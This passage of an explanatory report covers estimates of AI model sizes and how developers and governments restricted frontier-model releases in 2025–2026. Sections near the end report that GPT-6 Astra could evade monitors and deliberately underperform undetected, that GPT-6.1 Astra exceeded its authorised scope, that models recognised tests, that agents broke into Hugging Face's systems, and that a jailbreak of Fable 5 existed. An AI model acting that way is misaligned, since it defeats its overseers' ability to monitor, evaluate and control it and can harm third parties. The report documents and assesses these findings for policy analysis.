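| FACTS Parametric, recall of facts | 27.1 | 33.9 | 62.6 |
| MMLU, exams in 57 subjects | 87.8 | 88.7 | 90.1 |
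| BBH, difficult BIG-Bench tasks | 87.6 | 86.9 | 87.5 |
| GSM8K, school mathematics | 91.1 | 90.8 | 92.6 |
| BigCodeBench, programming | 63.9 | 56.8 | 59.2 |

V4-Pro scores much higher than V4-Flash on factual recall but only slightly higher on most other tasks. The obvious explanation is that experts add room to store facts even when they are inactive, but this comparison cannot prove it, because V4-Pro also has almost four times as many active parameters and took almost four times as much compute to train. V4-Flash's scores on several of the other tasks were also already so high that they left little room for improvement. V4-Flash scores higher than V3.2 on factual recall despite having less than half as many total parameters, so data and training methods matter too.

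The difference persists after reinforcement learning. DeepSeek reports that V4-Flash performs similarly to V4-Pro on reasoning tasks if it can write longer chains of thought, but remains behind on knowledge and on the hardest tasks that require many steps of tool use. Longer chains of thought help less with knowledge because they cannot easily recover facts that the model never stored.

Independent tests also find a strong but imperfect relation between size and knowledge. *JFinBench* (2026), a set of questions from Japanese financial certification exams, compares nine open models. Total parameters and scores correlate at 0.82, so size accounts for about two-thirds of the variation. But a newer version of DeepSeek's Flash model beat Kimi K2.6, Mistral Large 4 and another trillion-parameter model, though it has about half as many parameters as they do. K3.1 Pro scored 3.5 points higher than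 K3, which is the same size.

### Why 2.8 trillion is not 16 times GPT-3

K3 has 16 times as many parameters as GPT-3's 175 billion, but it uses only 104 billion of them for each token, about 60% as many as GPT-3. It therefore needs less computation per token. Compared with GPT-2, K3 has 1,800 times as many parameters in total but uses only about 67 times as many per token.

K3 has 16 times as many parameters as GPT-3 but needs only about four times the memory to store them, because Moonshot trained it to work with parameters stored in about half a byte each. Its file is roughly 1.4 terabytes, compared with 350 gigabytes for GPT-3.

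Active parameter counts can also mislead, because they leave out the computation used to compare tokens during attention. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has a third more active parameters than V3.2. But DeepSeek estimates that with a million tokens of context, V4-Pro needs only 27% as much computation as V3.2 for each new token, because its attention mechanism compresses the earlier text.

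## 2025 and 2026: estimating the size of undisclosed models

The makers of the leading closed models publish prices and benchmark scores but not parameter counts, which the makers of open models do publish. When SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company (formerly xAI), released Grok 4.5 in July 2026, it advertised benchmark results and a price of $6 per million output tokens, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Musk had given the model's size in a post ten days earlier.

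In 2024, Erdil estimated model sizes from price and speed. Since then, outsiders have also had evidence from tests of how many obscure facts a model knows and from Musk's public statements.

### Obscure facts as a measure of size

In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026), Bojie Li, chief scientist of the start-up Pine AI, proposed estimating a model's size by testing how many obscure facts it knows. A model can solve an unfamiliar sum with a general method, but it cannot work out the year a small town in Maine was founded, so it must have stored that fact. Each parameter can store only a few bits of information, with published estimates ranging from about 1.4 to 3.6 bits. A model that knows more unrelated facts therefore needs more parameters, whatever its design.

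A very large model will still look small if its training text left out the facts in question, or if its developer trained it to decline to answer whenever it is unsure.

Li collected 1,400 questions and gave them to six "landmark" models of increasing strength. He then divided the questions into seven tiers of 200 according to the weakest model that answered each one correctly.

| Tier | First landmark model to answer correctly | Example of a question |
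|---|---|---|
| 1 | Qwen 2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | What is the capital of Norway? |
| 2 | Qwen 2.5, 7.6 billion | Who composed the *Enigma Variations*? |
| 3 | Qwen 3, 32 billion | When was Hunan Normal University founded? |
| 4 | Qwen 3, 235 billion | When was Lawrence Heritage State Park founded? |
| 5 | Kimi K2.5, 1 trillion | When was the town of Eliot, Maine, founded? |
| 6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro, size undisclosed | When was the Museu da Misericórdia founded? |
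| 7 | None | In what country is Tadekho Hill? |

A model's score is the average of its seven tier scores. In the first version of the paper, from April 2026, Li plotted the scores of 89 open models against the logarithm of their size and fitted a straight line:

score = 0.147 × log₁₀ N + 0.132

N is the total number of parameters in billions, so a model with ten times as many parameters scores 14.7 points higher. To estimate the size of a closed model, he solved the equation for N:

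N = 10^((score − 0.132) / 0.147)

GPT-5.5 scored 71.9%, which put it at about 9.7 trillion parameters. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 68.0%, which put it at 5.3 trillion. Both estimates are well above the size of the largest open model in the fit, which had 1.6 trillion.

### How a scoring rule multiplied the estimates

In May 2026 two outside researchers reran Li's code and found that it raised negative average scores to zero, although the paper said Li had left them unchanged. A correct answer earned 1 point, an admission of ignorance 0 and a wrong answer −1, so a model that guessed badly could have a negative average on a hard tier.

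This floor helps small models far more than large ones, because small models guess wrong on most hard questions. Two hypothetical models illustrate this.

| | Tier averages, from 1 to 7 | Score without the floor | Score with the floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model | 0.9, 0.6, 0, −0.5, −0.8, −0.9, −0.9 | −23% | 21% |
| Large model | 1, 1, 0.95, 0.8, 0.6, 0.2, −0.3 | 61% | 65% |

The floor raises the small model's score by 44 points and the large model's by 4, which makes the fitted line flatter. On a flatter line, a closed model that scores slightly above the best open models is estimated to be much larger than they are.

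The researchers also flagged 131 questions, about 9% of the total, as ambiguous or wrong. Many asked about a computer scientist who shared a name with another. With these questions and the floor removed, a tenfold increase in size corresponded to a gain of about 28 points instead of 15. If a model scores 10 points above the line's value for one trillion parameters, its estimated size is 4.8 trillion parameters with the original slope and 2.3 trillion with the corrected one.

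The estimate for GPT-5.5 fell to 1.5 trillion parameters, with a 90% interval from 0.26 to 8.3 trillion. Most of the drop came from removing the floor, which alone lowered the estimate for the version without extended reasoning from 8.8 trillion to 1.9 trillion.

The 1.5 trillion figure is only a rough estimate. The corrected line accounts for about 82% of the variation in the open models' scores, down from 92% for the original line, and its estimates can be off by a factor of 5.7 in either direction. The correction did improve the estimate for one model near the top of the range, Kimi K2.5, which has 1.04 trillion parameters. Its estimate went from 3.1 trillion to 0.68 trillion. But one model is weak evidence, especially since Li had used it to sort the questions.

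The two researchers presented their figure as a sign that the method was fragile. Li largely agreed and conceded that it could not yet reliably estimate the size of closed models. He had built the first version in about four days with an AI agent and posted it without outside review.

The relation between size and factual recall still held after the check. So did the finding that, among open models of the same size, newer ones did not score noticeably higher on obscure facts than older ones. Scores on reasoning tests do rise over time. In the revised paper, Li finds that at a fixed size, scores on the science test GPQA Diamond rose by about 2 percentage points a month, so a high score there may only mean that a model is recent. Because factual recall is more stable, it is a better basis for comparing models released years apart.

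### The revised estimates

Li's revision, which dates from July 2026 or later, drops the penalty for wrong answers. No tier average can then be negative, and the question of a floor disappears. He also removed 89 questions and raised the number of open models to 93. The new line is

score = 0.159 × log₁₀ N + 0.242

and it accounts for 91% of the variation. GPT-5.5 now scores 82.6%, for an estimate of 4.7 trillion parameters. Claude Opus 4.6 comes out at 1.6 trillion, less than a third of its original figure.

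To test the line, Li left out each open model in turn, refitted the line to the others and estimated the missing model's size. The estimate was within a factor of two for 72% of the models and a factor of three for 86%. Some estimates were much further off, such as 18 billion parameters for Llama 4 Scout, which has 109 billion, and 490 billion for Nvidia's Nemotron-70B.

Dropping the penalty leaves researchers less to adjust, which is a fair reason to prefer it, but it does not make the estimates correct. A penalty of a quarter of a point fits the open models slightly better, and a full point changes the order of the closed ones. The estimate for GPT-4.1 falls from 2.2 trillion parameters to 1.2 trillion because the model almost always guesses, while the estimate for Claude Opus 4.7 (without extended reasoning) rises from 0.54 trillion to 1.2 trillion because it often declines. Across all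 the combinations of penalty and floor in the revised paper, the estimate for GPT-5.5 ranges from just under 1 trillion to 4.9 trillion, based on the same set of answers.

Refusals distort the Claude figures most. Claude 3.7 Sonnet declined to answer 15% of the tier 5 questions and scored 72.6% overall. Its successor, Sonnet 4, declined 85% of them and scored 51.1%. By the revised formula, these scores correspond to about 1.1 trillion and 49 billion parameters, respectively. Anthropic may have changed the model's size, but a twentyfold cut is much less likely than a change in how readily the model declines to answer. Li therefore treats estimates for models that decline many questions as lower bounds. His estimate of 236 billion parameters for Claude Opus 4.8 is also hard to reconcile with its output price, which is about four times that of Grok 4.5.

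Above a trillion parameters, the line depends on very few models, chiefly DeepSeek-V4-Pro and two versions of Kimi K2. Adding Kimi K3, whose size is public and almost twice that of the largest model in the fit, would test whether the line stays straight in the range where most of the disputed estimates lie.

The same questions also give some evidence about which products share a model. Two models that give the same wrong answer to an obscure question probably have a common origin. GPT-5 and the more expensive GPT-5 Pro gave the same wrong answer to 56% of the hard questions that both missed, and their scores differed by only 1.2 points, so GPT-5 Pro is probably the same model with more computation per answer. For GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, the figure was below 10%, which suggests that OpenAI trained them separately or changed the underlying model substantially. Li calls such findings suggestive,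 because each rests on a few dozen questions at most. Still, they are a reason not to assume that a name like "GPT-5" refers to one size.

### Musk's figures

Musk has been unusually willing to give parameter counts. In November 2025 he told an investment conference that Grok 5 would have 6 trillion parameters, twice as many as either Grok 3 or Grok 4, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Reveals Grok 5 Coming in 2026* (2025). That implies 3 trillion for each of the earlier models. He expected to release Grok 5 in early 2026.

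The models that followed were smaller. On 28 June 2026 Musk wrote that Grok 4.5 was based on a model with 1.5 trillion parameters. NDTV Profit's *Elon Musk Unveils Grok 4.5 Private Beta, Claims AI Rivals Claude Opus* (2026) adds that this was about three times the size of the 0.5-trillion-parameter model then answering users on X, which was apparently Grok 4.20. If all these numbers are right, the company cut its main model to a sixth of its former size and then tripled it, so Grok 4.5, which Axios described as the company's smartest model yet, had half as many parameters as Grok 4.

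Musk runs the company that trained the models, so he can know these figures. Nobody outside the company can check them, and he had a reason to impress the investors who heard the 3 and 6 trillion figures. The 0.5 trillion figure is a little easier to believe, because a small number is less of a boast. His figures for models still in training are plans, and a developer can change the design or never release the model. When SpaceX had to describe those plans in its stock-market filing, it was vaguer, and said it expected the next generation of Grok to reach "multiple trillions of parameters" (quoted in *xAI burned $6.4B last year*, 2026).

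He has no comparable access to the size of Anthropic's Claude models, so his figures for them deserve no more weight than another outsider's guess. SpaceXAI leases computing capacity to Anthropic, but the number of chips a customer rents does not reveal how large its models are, because a small model with many users can occupy as many chips as a large one with few. His claim that Grok 4.5 performs about as well as Claude Opus also does not imply that the two are similar in size.

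The Grok figures are more useful as a test of Li's method, because he fitted his line only to open models. The table gives all sizes in trillions of parameters, with 90% ranges in brackets.

| Model | Li's first version | Reanalysis | Li's revised version | Musk's statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 9.7 (3.2–29) | 1.5 (0.26–8.3) | 4.7 (1.5–15) | – |
| GPT-5 | 4.1 (1.4–12) | 1.3 (0.23–7.6) | 2.0 (0.61–6.3) | – |
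| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5.3 (1.8–16) | 1.4 (0.25–8.0) | 1.6 (0.50–5.1) | – |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4.0 (1.4–12) | 1.1 (0.20–6.5) | 0.74 (0.23–2.4) | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.2 (0.4–3.6) | – | 3.0 (0.94–9.6) | – |
| Grok 3 | – | – | 2.1 (0.64–6.6) | 3 |
| Grok 4 | – | – | 2.0 (0.62–6.3) | 3 |
| Grok 4.20 | 0.54 (0.18–1.6) | 0.77 (0.14–4.4) | 0.69 (0.22–2.2) | 0.5 |
| Grok 4.5 | – | – | – | 1.5 |

The revised estimates are within a factor of 1.5 of Musk's figures for all three models that can be compared, and they correctly place Grok 4.20 well below the other two. This is encouraging, but the test covers only three models from one developer, and a range that spans a factor of ten is likely to contain the correct figure.

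The revised formula fits GPT-4 less well. It converts the model's score of 68.6% to about 620 billion parameters, which is roughly a third of the reported 1.8 trillion and only just within the stated margin of error. GPT-4o scored 65.4%, which gives about 390 billion, near the top of the range that Erdil had inferred from its price and speed. The two methods therefore roughly agree on GPT-4o's size, but the probes suggest that it is about a third smaller than GPT-4, while Erdil's method suggests that it is almost nine-tenths smaller.

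### Erdil's two forecasts

In December 2024 Erdil forecast what would follow the period of smaller models. He gave an 80% chance that most next-generation models would be larger than GPT-4, and a 60% chance that sizes would then grow less than tenfold over three years.

The first forecast can be checked against a leading model from each of four developers: GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4. Li's revised estimates put all of them above GPT-4's reported 1.8 trillion parameters except Opus 4.5, at about 0.9 trillion. But all four ranges include 1.8 trillion. Even the range for GPT-5.5 Pro, which has the highest revised estimate at 5.3 trillion, starts at 1.7 trillion. The reanalysis instead puts GPT-5, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 below GPT-4's reported size.

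Comparing scores directly avoids some of this uncertainty, because an error that affects every model equally cancels out. All four models answered more questions correctly than GPT-4 did, and Claude did so despite its tendency to decline questions. However, the higher scores could partly reflect more training text, in which the rarer facts appeared more often. Grok 4 is the only one of the four whose size was given by someone who could know it, and that figure, 3 trillion parameters, is well above the 1.8 trillion figure for GPT-4.

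Erdil was probably right about the flagships, but this is less clear for "most models" if the term includes the cheaper ones that many people use. Grok 4.20 was far smaller than GPT-4 if Musk's figure is correct, and Li estimates that GPT-5.1 has 0.63 trillion parameters. The probes and Musk's statements are not enough to determine how many of the cheaper models are smaller than GPT-4.

The second forecast cannot be judged yet, because its three years run from December 2024 to December 2027, or end later if the count starts with the next generation's release. So far it looks likely to hold. Tenfold growth from about 2 trillion parameters would reach 20 trillion, while the highest revised estimate for a flagship is 5.3 trillion and Musk plans 6 trillion for Grok 5. Growth could still speed up. The largest open models have recently grown about 2.5-fold a year, a pace that would increase sizes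 sixteenfold in three years, although those models started from a smaller size.

Outsiders may struggle to judge the outcome even after the deadline. Li's method has a margin of error of about threefold in either direction, so it could not reliably distinguish a model with 20 trillion parameters from one with 8 trillion.

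## 2025 and 2026: release by user and by risk

OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages, each with a larger model. That approach stopped making sense once developers kept sizes secret and small models could outperform large ones. In 2025 and 2026, the leading developers based release decisions on what a model could do in tests. They also began to offer one model in several versions, so a security company might get abilities that the public did not.

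### The thresholds and what they trigger

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds for each of three kinds of ability that could lead to severe harm, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

| Ability | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives people with basic technical training real help in making a known threat | Helps an expert create a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a biological threat from start to finish without people |
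| Cybersecurity | Automates attacks on reasonably well-protected targets, or the discovery and use of valuable flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without people, or carries out new kinds of attack given only a goal |
| AI self-improvement | Helps every OpenAI researcher as much as a strong mid-career engineer would have in 2024 | Fully automates AI research |

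If a model reaches High in biology or cybersecurity, OpenAI must have safeguards against misuse before releasing it, and must tighten security during development. For a model that reaches High in cybersecurity, OpenAI must also protect against the model's own unauthorised actions before using it on a large scale inside the company. A model that reaches High in self-improvement requires only the tighter security. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI must halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards, even if it does not plan to release the model. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, the company's leaders decide, and a committee of the board oversees them.

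The High threshold for biology compares a model's help with the tools available in 2021. A rival's release therefore does not lower the model's measured risk, although it could under NTIA's test of marginal risk.

Anthropic's equivalent is its Responsible Scaling Policy. In May 2025 the company could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 would significantly help people with basic technical training to make chemical or biological weapons. This triggered the policy's third safety level, which involved stronger protection of the weights against theft and filters for weapons-related requests. Higher thresholds covered help to state weapons programmes and the automation of AI research. The policy had no formal threshold for cyberattacks at the time, only a commitment to investigate them. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy around published risk reports. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety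 restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company also dropped its pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, and would no longer pause without a significant lead over competitors.

Cybersecurity ability soon became the deciding factor in most releases. OpenAI judged GPT-5.2-Codex, a programming model from December 2025, to be below the High level of cybersecurity ability. It first treated a model as High in February 2026 and rated one Critical that September.

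### Mythos Preview and the order against Fable 5

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 but did not release it to the public. The company reported that the model had found thousands of serious, previously unknown security flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. It gave selected organisations access through Project Glasswing so that they could repair important software before attackers had similar tools.

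About two months later, on 9 June, the company introduced two models, both of which were offline three days later. Claude Fable 5 was for general use and had safeguards against cyber misuse, while Claude Mythos 5 was for selected users.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that a letter received at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June ordered the company to cut off all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. The Bridge Chronicle's *Anthropic Suspends Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 AI Tools* names the Department of Commerce as the sender. The order did not cover American users, but Anthropic switched off both models for everyone to be sure of complying. The suspension lasted about 18 days.

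The letter contained no details of the security concern. Anthropic understood that someone had shown the government a way to jailbreak Fable 5 by asking it to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws. The company reviewed a demonstration and said the flaws were minor, already known, and could be found by other public models such as GPT-5.5. It added that in thousands of hours of trying, no tester had found a universal jailbreak, meaning one that unlocks a wide range of cyber abilities.

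If that account is right, the jailbreak added almost nothing to what an attacker could already do, and the order was disproportionate. But the account comes from Anthropic, which wanted its product back online and was partly guessing at the government's reasons. The government may have had evidence it did not share. Outsiders cannot tell whether it did, which is a serious weakness in a decision that affected, by Anthropic's count, hundreds of millions of people.

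OpenAI opened GPT-5.6 to selected users on 26 June, while Fable 5 was still offline, and to the public on 9 July. The family had three models: Sol, the flagship; Terra, which was cheaper; and Luna, the fastest and cheapest. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) treats all three as High in both cybersecurity and biology, so even Luna needed the same class of safeguards as Sol. In 2019, by contrast, OpenAI had considered the smallest GPT-2 safe enough to publish at once.

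### GPT-6 Astra

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical cyber abilities in Astra, a model it was still developing. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet new security controls and began to monitor every agentic use of the model.

OpenAI was already being careful after its agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during a cyber test in July. Astra was not involved. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release. The company kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. Its new monitoring system used about 20% as much compute as the activity it monitored.

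OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives the evidence:

- Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 78.5%, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI's new Astra model can code better*.
- Astra might have seen some of those flaws in training, so OpenAI built another test from 20 serious flaws disclosed between June and August. Astra again did much better than Sol, and used two flaws that nobody had reported before.
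- In tests led by experts, it broke out of a well-protected browser and ran commands on the computer when the browser opened a file. It also combined several flaws in an operating system to gain full control from an ordinary account.

Two days later OpenAI released the model to organisations in Daybreak, its access programme for cyber defenders, with paying ChatGPT users and developers to follow within days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). The public version can review code for security problems but refuses to write even a demonstration attack. OpenAI gave a small group of testers access for advanced cyber work and planned to add more defenders later through a tier called Daybreak Blue.

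The framework required a halt until OpenAI had specified safeguards for the Critical level. OpenAI announced stricter controls on the day it reported the risk, stopped the work that did not meet them and continued the rest. It concluded 25 days later that the safeguards were sufficient for release. This may well have satisfied the rule, since the work that continued had to meet the new controls. But OpenAI wrote the standard after it had a model that needed one, and it judged its own compliance.

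The safeguards had improved but were still imperfect. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for Sol, and separate classifiers provide another layer of defence. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also reports that Astra followed safety restrictions more reliably than Sol, but could sometimes evade the company's monitors when testers told it to try.

### From GPT-6.1 to GPT-6.2

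Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) reported on 28 September, citing the WSJ, that OpenAI had dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope. Limiting access to trusted users would not fix this behaviour, because a model that exceeds its instructions can do so for an honest user too. OpenAI did sell GPT-6.1 Sol, the lighter model of that generation.

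Three releases followed within two weeks in November. On the 5th, OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* introduced a specialised model, offered to defenders through Daybreak and trained to stay within the limits a researcher sets.

Anthropic then released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2. They are the same underlying model with different safeguards, as Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) explains. When a Fable user asks for help with a high-risk cyber task or with most kinds of biology research, a classifier blocks the request and an older model answers instead. Organisations can apply for Mythos through separate verification programmes for cybersecurity and life sciences. Both models have the same standard price.

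Mythos 5.2 found 89.6% of 1,829 published software flaws in a test by Anthropic, compared with 81.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 without safeguards. During training, Anthropic also limited the model's progress in kinds of research that could speed up AI development, such as improving the design of language models. These limits apply to everyone, including Mythos users, because an access programme cannot restore abilities the model never learned.

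OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol on 17 November. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad por el riesgo* (2026) reports that both reached Critical in cybersecurity, and that Astra was the first model OpenAI had released to the public at High in self-improvement. On recently disclosed browser flaws, GPT-6.2 Astra ran its own code in 53.5% of attempts and GPT-6.2 Sol in 50.5%, compared with 31.5% for GPT-6 Astra, the flagship from September. Because Sol performed nearly as well as GPT-6.2 Astra and costs a quarter as much per token, holding back only GPT-6.2 Astra would have left most of the risk in place.

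In the same tests, the security firm Irregular had Astra attack widely used systems. Astra found and exploited previously unknown flaws in them, but no model solved the 15 hardest challenges or broke into a fully protected target.

### The cases beside GPT-2

| Release | Withheld, and from whom | Who decided | Finding | How long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 2019 | The three larger sizes, from everyone except research partners | OpenAI | Convincing text that people might misuse | Up to nine months |
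| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | The whole model, from all but selected organisations | Anthropic | Thousands of unknown software flaws | No general release; Fable 5 followed in two months |
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026 | Both models, from foreign nationals by order and from everyone in practice | US government | A reported jailbreak | About 18 days |
| GPT-5.6, June 2026 | All three models, from all but selected users | OpenAI | High in cybersecurity and biology | 13 days |
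| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Advanced cyber functions, from users without special access | OpenAI | Critical in cybersecurity | No end date |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | The whole model, from the public | OpenAI | Exceeded its authorised scope in tests | Never released; GPT-6.2 followed in seven weeks |
| Claude Fable 5.2, November 2026 | High-risk cyber tasks and most biology research, from unverified users | Anthropic | Strong results in finding flaws | No end date |
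| GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, November 2026 | Higher-risk cyber help, from users without special access | OpenAI | Critical in cybersecurity | No end date |

GPT-2's restrictions were designed to be temporary, and each stage of its release replaced the one before. Most of the recent delays to whole models were shorter than GPT-2's, but the restrictions on cyber functions are open-ended. They work more like a licence, since users gain access by proving who they are. They also depend on the developer not releasing the weights, as Shevlane assumed when arguing for structured access.

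### Why the law counts training compute

Two laws set thresholds related to model size, both measured in training compute. Exceeding either threshold creates duties for the developer but does not by itself forbid a release. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must then test the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from attackers. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Developers must publish a report on each new model and tell the state about serious safety incidents, and those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework.

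A parameter count would have been a poor substitute because it ignores the amount of training text. The one in the 2023 US executive order had already proved a poor guide to harm, and Chinchilla beat Gopher with a quarter of the parameters. Mixture-of-experts models make the problem worse. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters and took about 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP to pre-train, just under the EU threshold. Llama 3.1 405B has a quarter as many parameters but took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, nearly four times the threshold.

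A legal duty based on compute, unlike one based on tests of ability, can apply before the model exists, because a developer can estimate compute from the planned number of parameters and tokens. Compute also roughly tracks cost, so a law based on it exempts universities and small companies.

But the link between training compute and danger has weakened. The mildest problem is overtraining, which means training a model on more data than the Chinchilla ratio recommends for its size. At 10²⁵ FLOP, that ratio gives a dense model with about 290 billion parameters and 5.8 trillion training tokens. The same compute could train a 70-billion-parameter model on 24 trillion tokens. By the refitted Chinchilla formula, the smaller model's loss would be only about 0.014 nats higher, and it would need a quarter as much computation to run. Far more people could afford to run the smaller model, but a legal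 threshold based on training compute treats the two alike.

Mixture-of-experts designs get a lower loss from the same compute, so better models can stay under a fixed threshold as designs improve. These designs also make it matter more which operations are counted. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's estimated training compute is 3% below 10²⁵ operations, but the estimate leaves out attention and everything after pre-training. At 8 operations per active parameter per token, reinforcement learning on about 760 billion generated tokens would bring the total above the threshold.

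Both laws count such later training, and SB 53 names reinforcement learning. But reinforcement learning can improve a model with less compute than pre-training. Epoch AI roughly estimated a tenfold saving in pre-training compute for 2025. With that saving, a model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP, the European threshold, could match an older kind of model trained with 10²⁶, the Californian threshold. Neither total includes the compute a model uses for long reasoning when it answers, which can further improve its abilities.

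Defenders can reply that these thresholds are only a first filter. The European Commission may designate a model below 10²⁵ FLOP, using criteria that include parameters, data, test results and number of users, and may also change the threshold. California's technology department must recommend updates to the state's definitions each year. This is a good reply if officials act quickly. Developers identified by a compute threshold still need to test their models, because the threshold can't replace the tests.

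### Can anyone rely on the tests?

The developers' own system measures the dangerous ability directly, but the developer designs the test, grades it and profits when the model passes. The Michael Dukakis Institute credits OpenAI with disclosing facts against its own interest, but objects that "Critical" is a threshold OpenAI set on its own scale, and that outsiders cannot compare it with another company's threshold.

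Three outside organisations, the UK AI Security Institute, METR and Frontier Design, tested the model behind Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 before its release. They could find problems that Anthropic had missed, but Anthropic still decided what to do about them.

A newer problem for both inside and outside testers is that models sometimes appear to recognise tests. Help Net Security reports that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 flagged that they might be in a test more often than any other recent Claude model. GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of recognising tests. A model that behaves well because it has detected a test may behave differently in real use, and Anthropic concedes that this makes its models harder to predict. In OpenAI's adversarial tests, GPT-6 Astra could deliberately underperform without its monitors detecting it. A high score on a hacking test is still solid evidence of ability, since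 a model cannot fake a working attack, but low scores and good behaviour are weaker evidence than they used to be.

### Unequal access and the choice of users

The restrictions also affect people with good reasons to use the blocked functions. OpenAI acknowledged that Astra's limits would stop some legitimate defensive work, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). GPT-6.2's filters are stricter, and Infobae reports that the new models are less useful than GPT-6 Astra even for permitted cyber tasks. Futurum Group's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra* notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all reserve their strongest cyber versions for vetted users, so ordinary businesses can buy only weaker versions.

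The developers' best reply is that people without access still get much of the benefit. Mozilla uses Mythos to find flaws in Firefox, and every Firefox user receives the fixes. Restrictions can also become more precise. Anthropic recorded about 55% fewer blocked requests with Fable 5.2 than with Fable 5.1 and says the protection is as strong. Business customers outside its verification programme can use Mythos 5.2 through a product that scans their code, which gives them the findings but not access to the unrestricted model.

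This works well for popular software, but it helps much less for a hospital or town council that runs old or custom-built systems and has no security team to apply for access. Such organisations are easy targets, and a programme that starts with the best-known defenders reaches them last.

The government order against Fable 5 sorted people by nationality, which is a poor guide to whether someone will misuse a model. It excluded Anthropic's foreign staff but, at least on paper, let American criminals keep using the model. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's guide, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, called the order an escalation in the use of export controls and advised companies to consider whether they need ways to check their users' nationality.

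There is still a case for giving governments a say, because they may know about threats that a company does not, and a company that loses money while its product is offline is a poor judge of that product. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a legal process that is transparent, fair and based on technical facts. That is the right test, and on the public evidence the June order failed it, because the developer received no written explanation and had no published standard to meet. Anthropic also warned that if a narrow jailbreak were enough for a recall, no developer could release a new model, because none can prevent every jailbreak.

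### Four months until open weights

All these controls become less effective when someone publishes a model with similar abilities. Epoch AI estimated in 2026 that the best open models were about four months behind the best closed ones. If that gap holds, an open model would match September 2026's GPT-6 Astra around January 2027. Four months is near the short end of the "policymaking runway" of months or years that NTIA had hoped for in 2024.

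The estimate describes general ability, so the lag in cybersecurity could be longer or shorter. Running a very large open model such as Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, takes expensive hardware. That would stop many amateurs from running it themselves, but not a state or a well-funded criminal group, and people without the hardware could rent access from a company that hosts the model.

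Copying may partly explain why the lag is so short. Anthropic says that other developers train models on Claude's output on an industrial scale, which can reproduce Claude's abilities without its safeguards. It claims that the defences it uses in Fable 5.2 cut the data such copiers collect by 90% to 99%. If the claim is accurate and copying matters as much as Anthropic suggests, the lag could grow. But open developers also improve their own methods, and better defences against copying would not slow that progress.

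The objection that a short delay achieves nothing was strong for GPT-2, because nobody could use the delay to make readers immune to false news. It is weaker for software, because a repaired flaw is closed to every later attacker, whatever model they use. Brian Grinstead, an engineer at Mozilla, said that each round of work with successive Claude models had left fewer and subtler flaws in Firefox. He also said that Mythos 5.2 found flaws at roughly twice the rate of Mythos 5.1, so earlier rounds had clearly missed many. Four months is a useful head start for software whose makers can repair it in weeks and update it automatically, but it is far too short for equipment that its owners update once a year or never.
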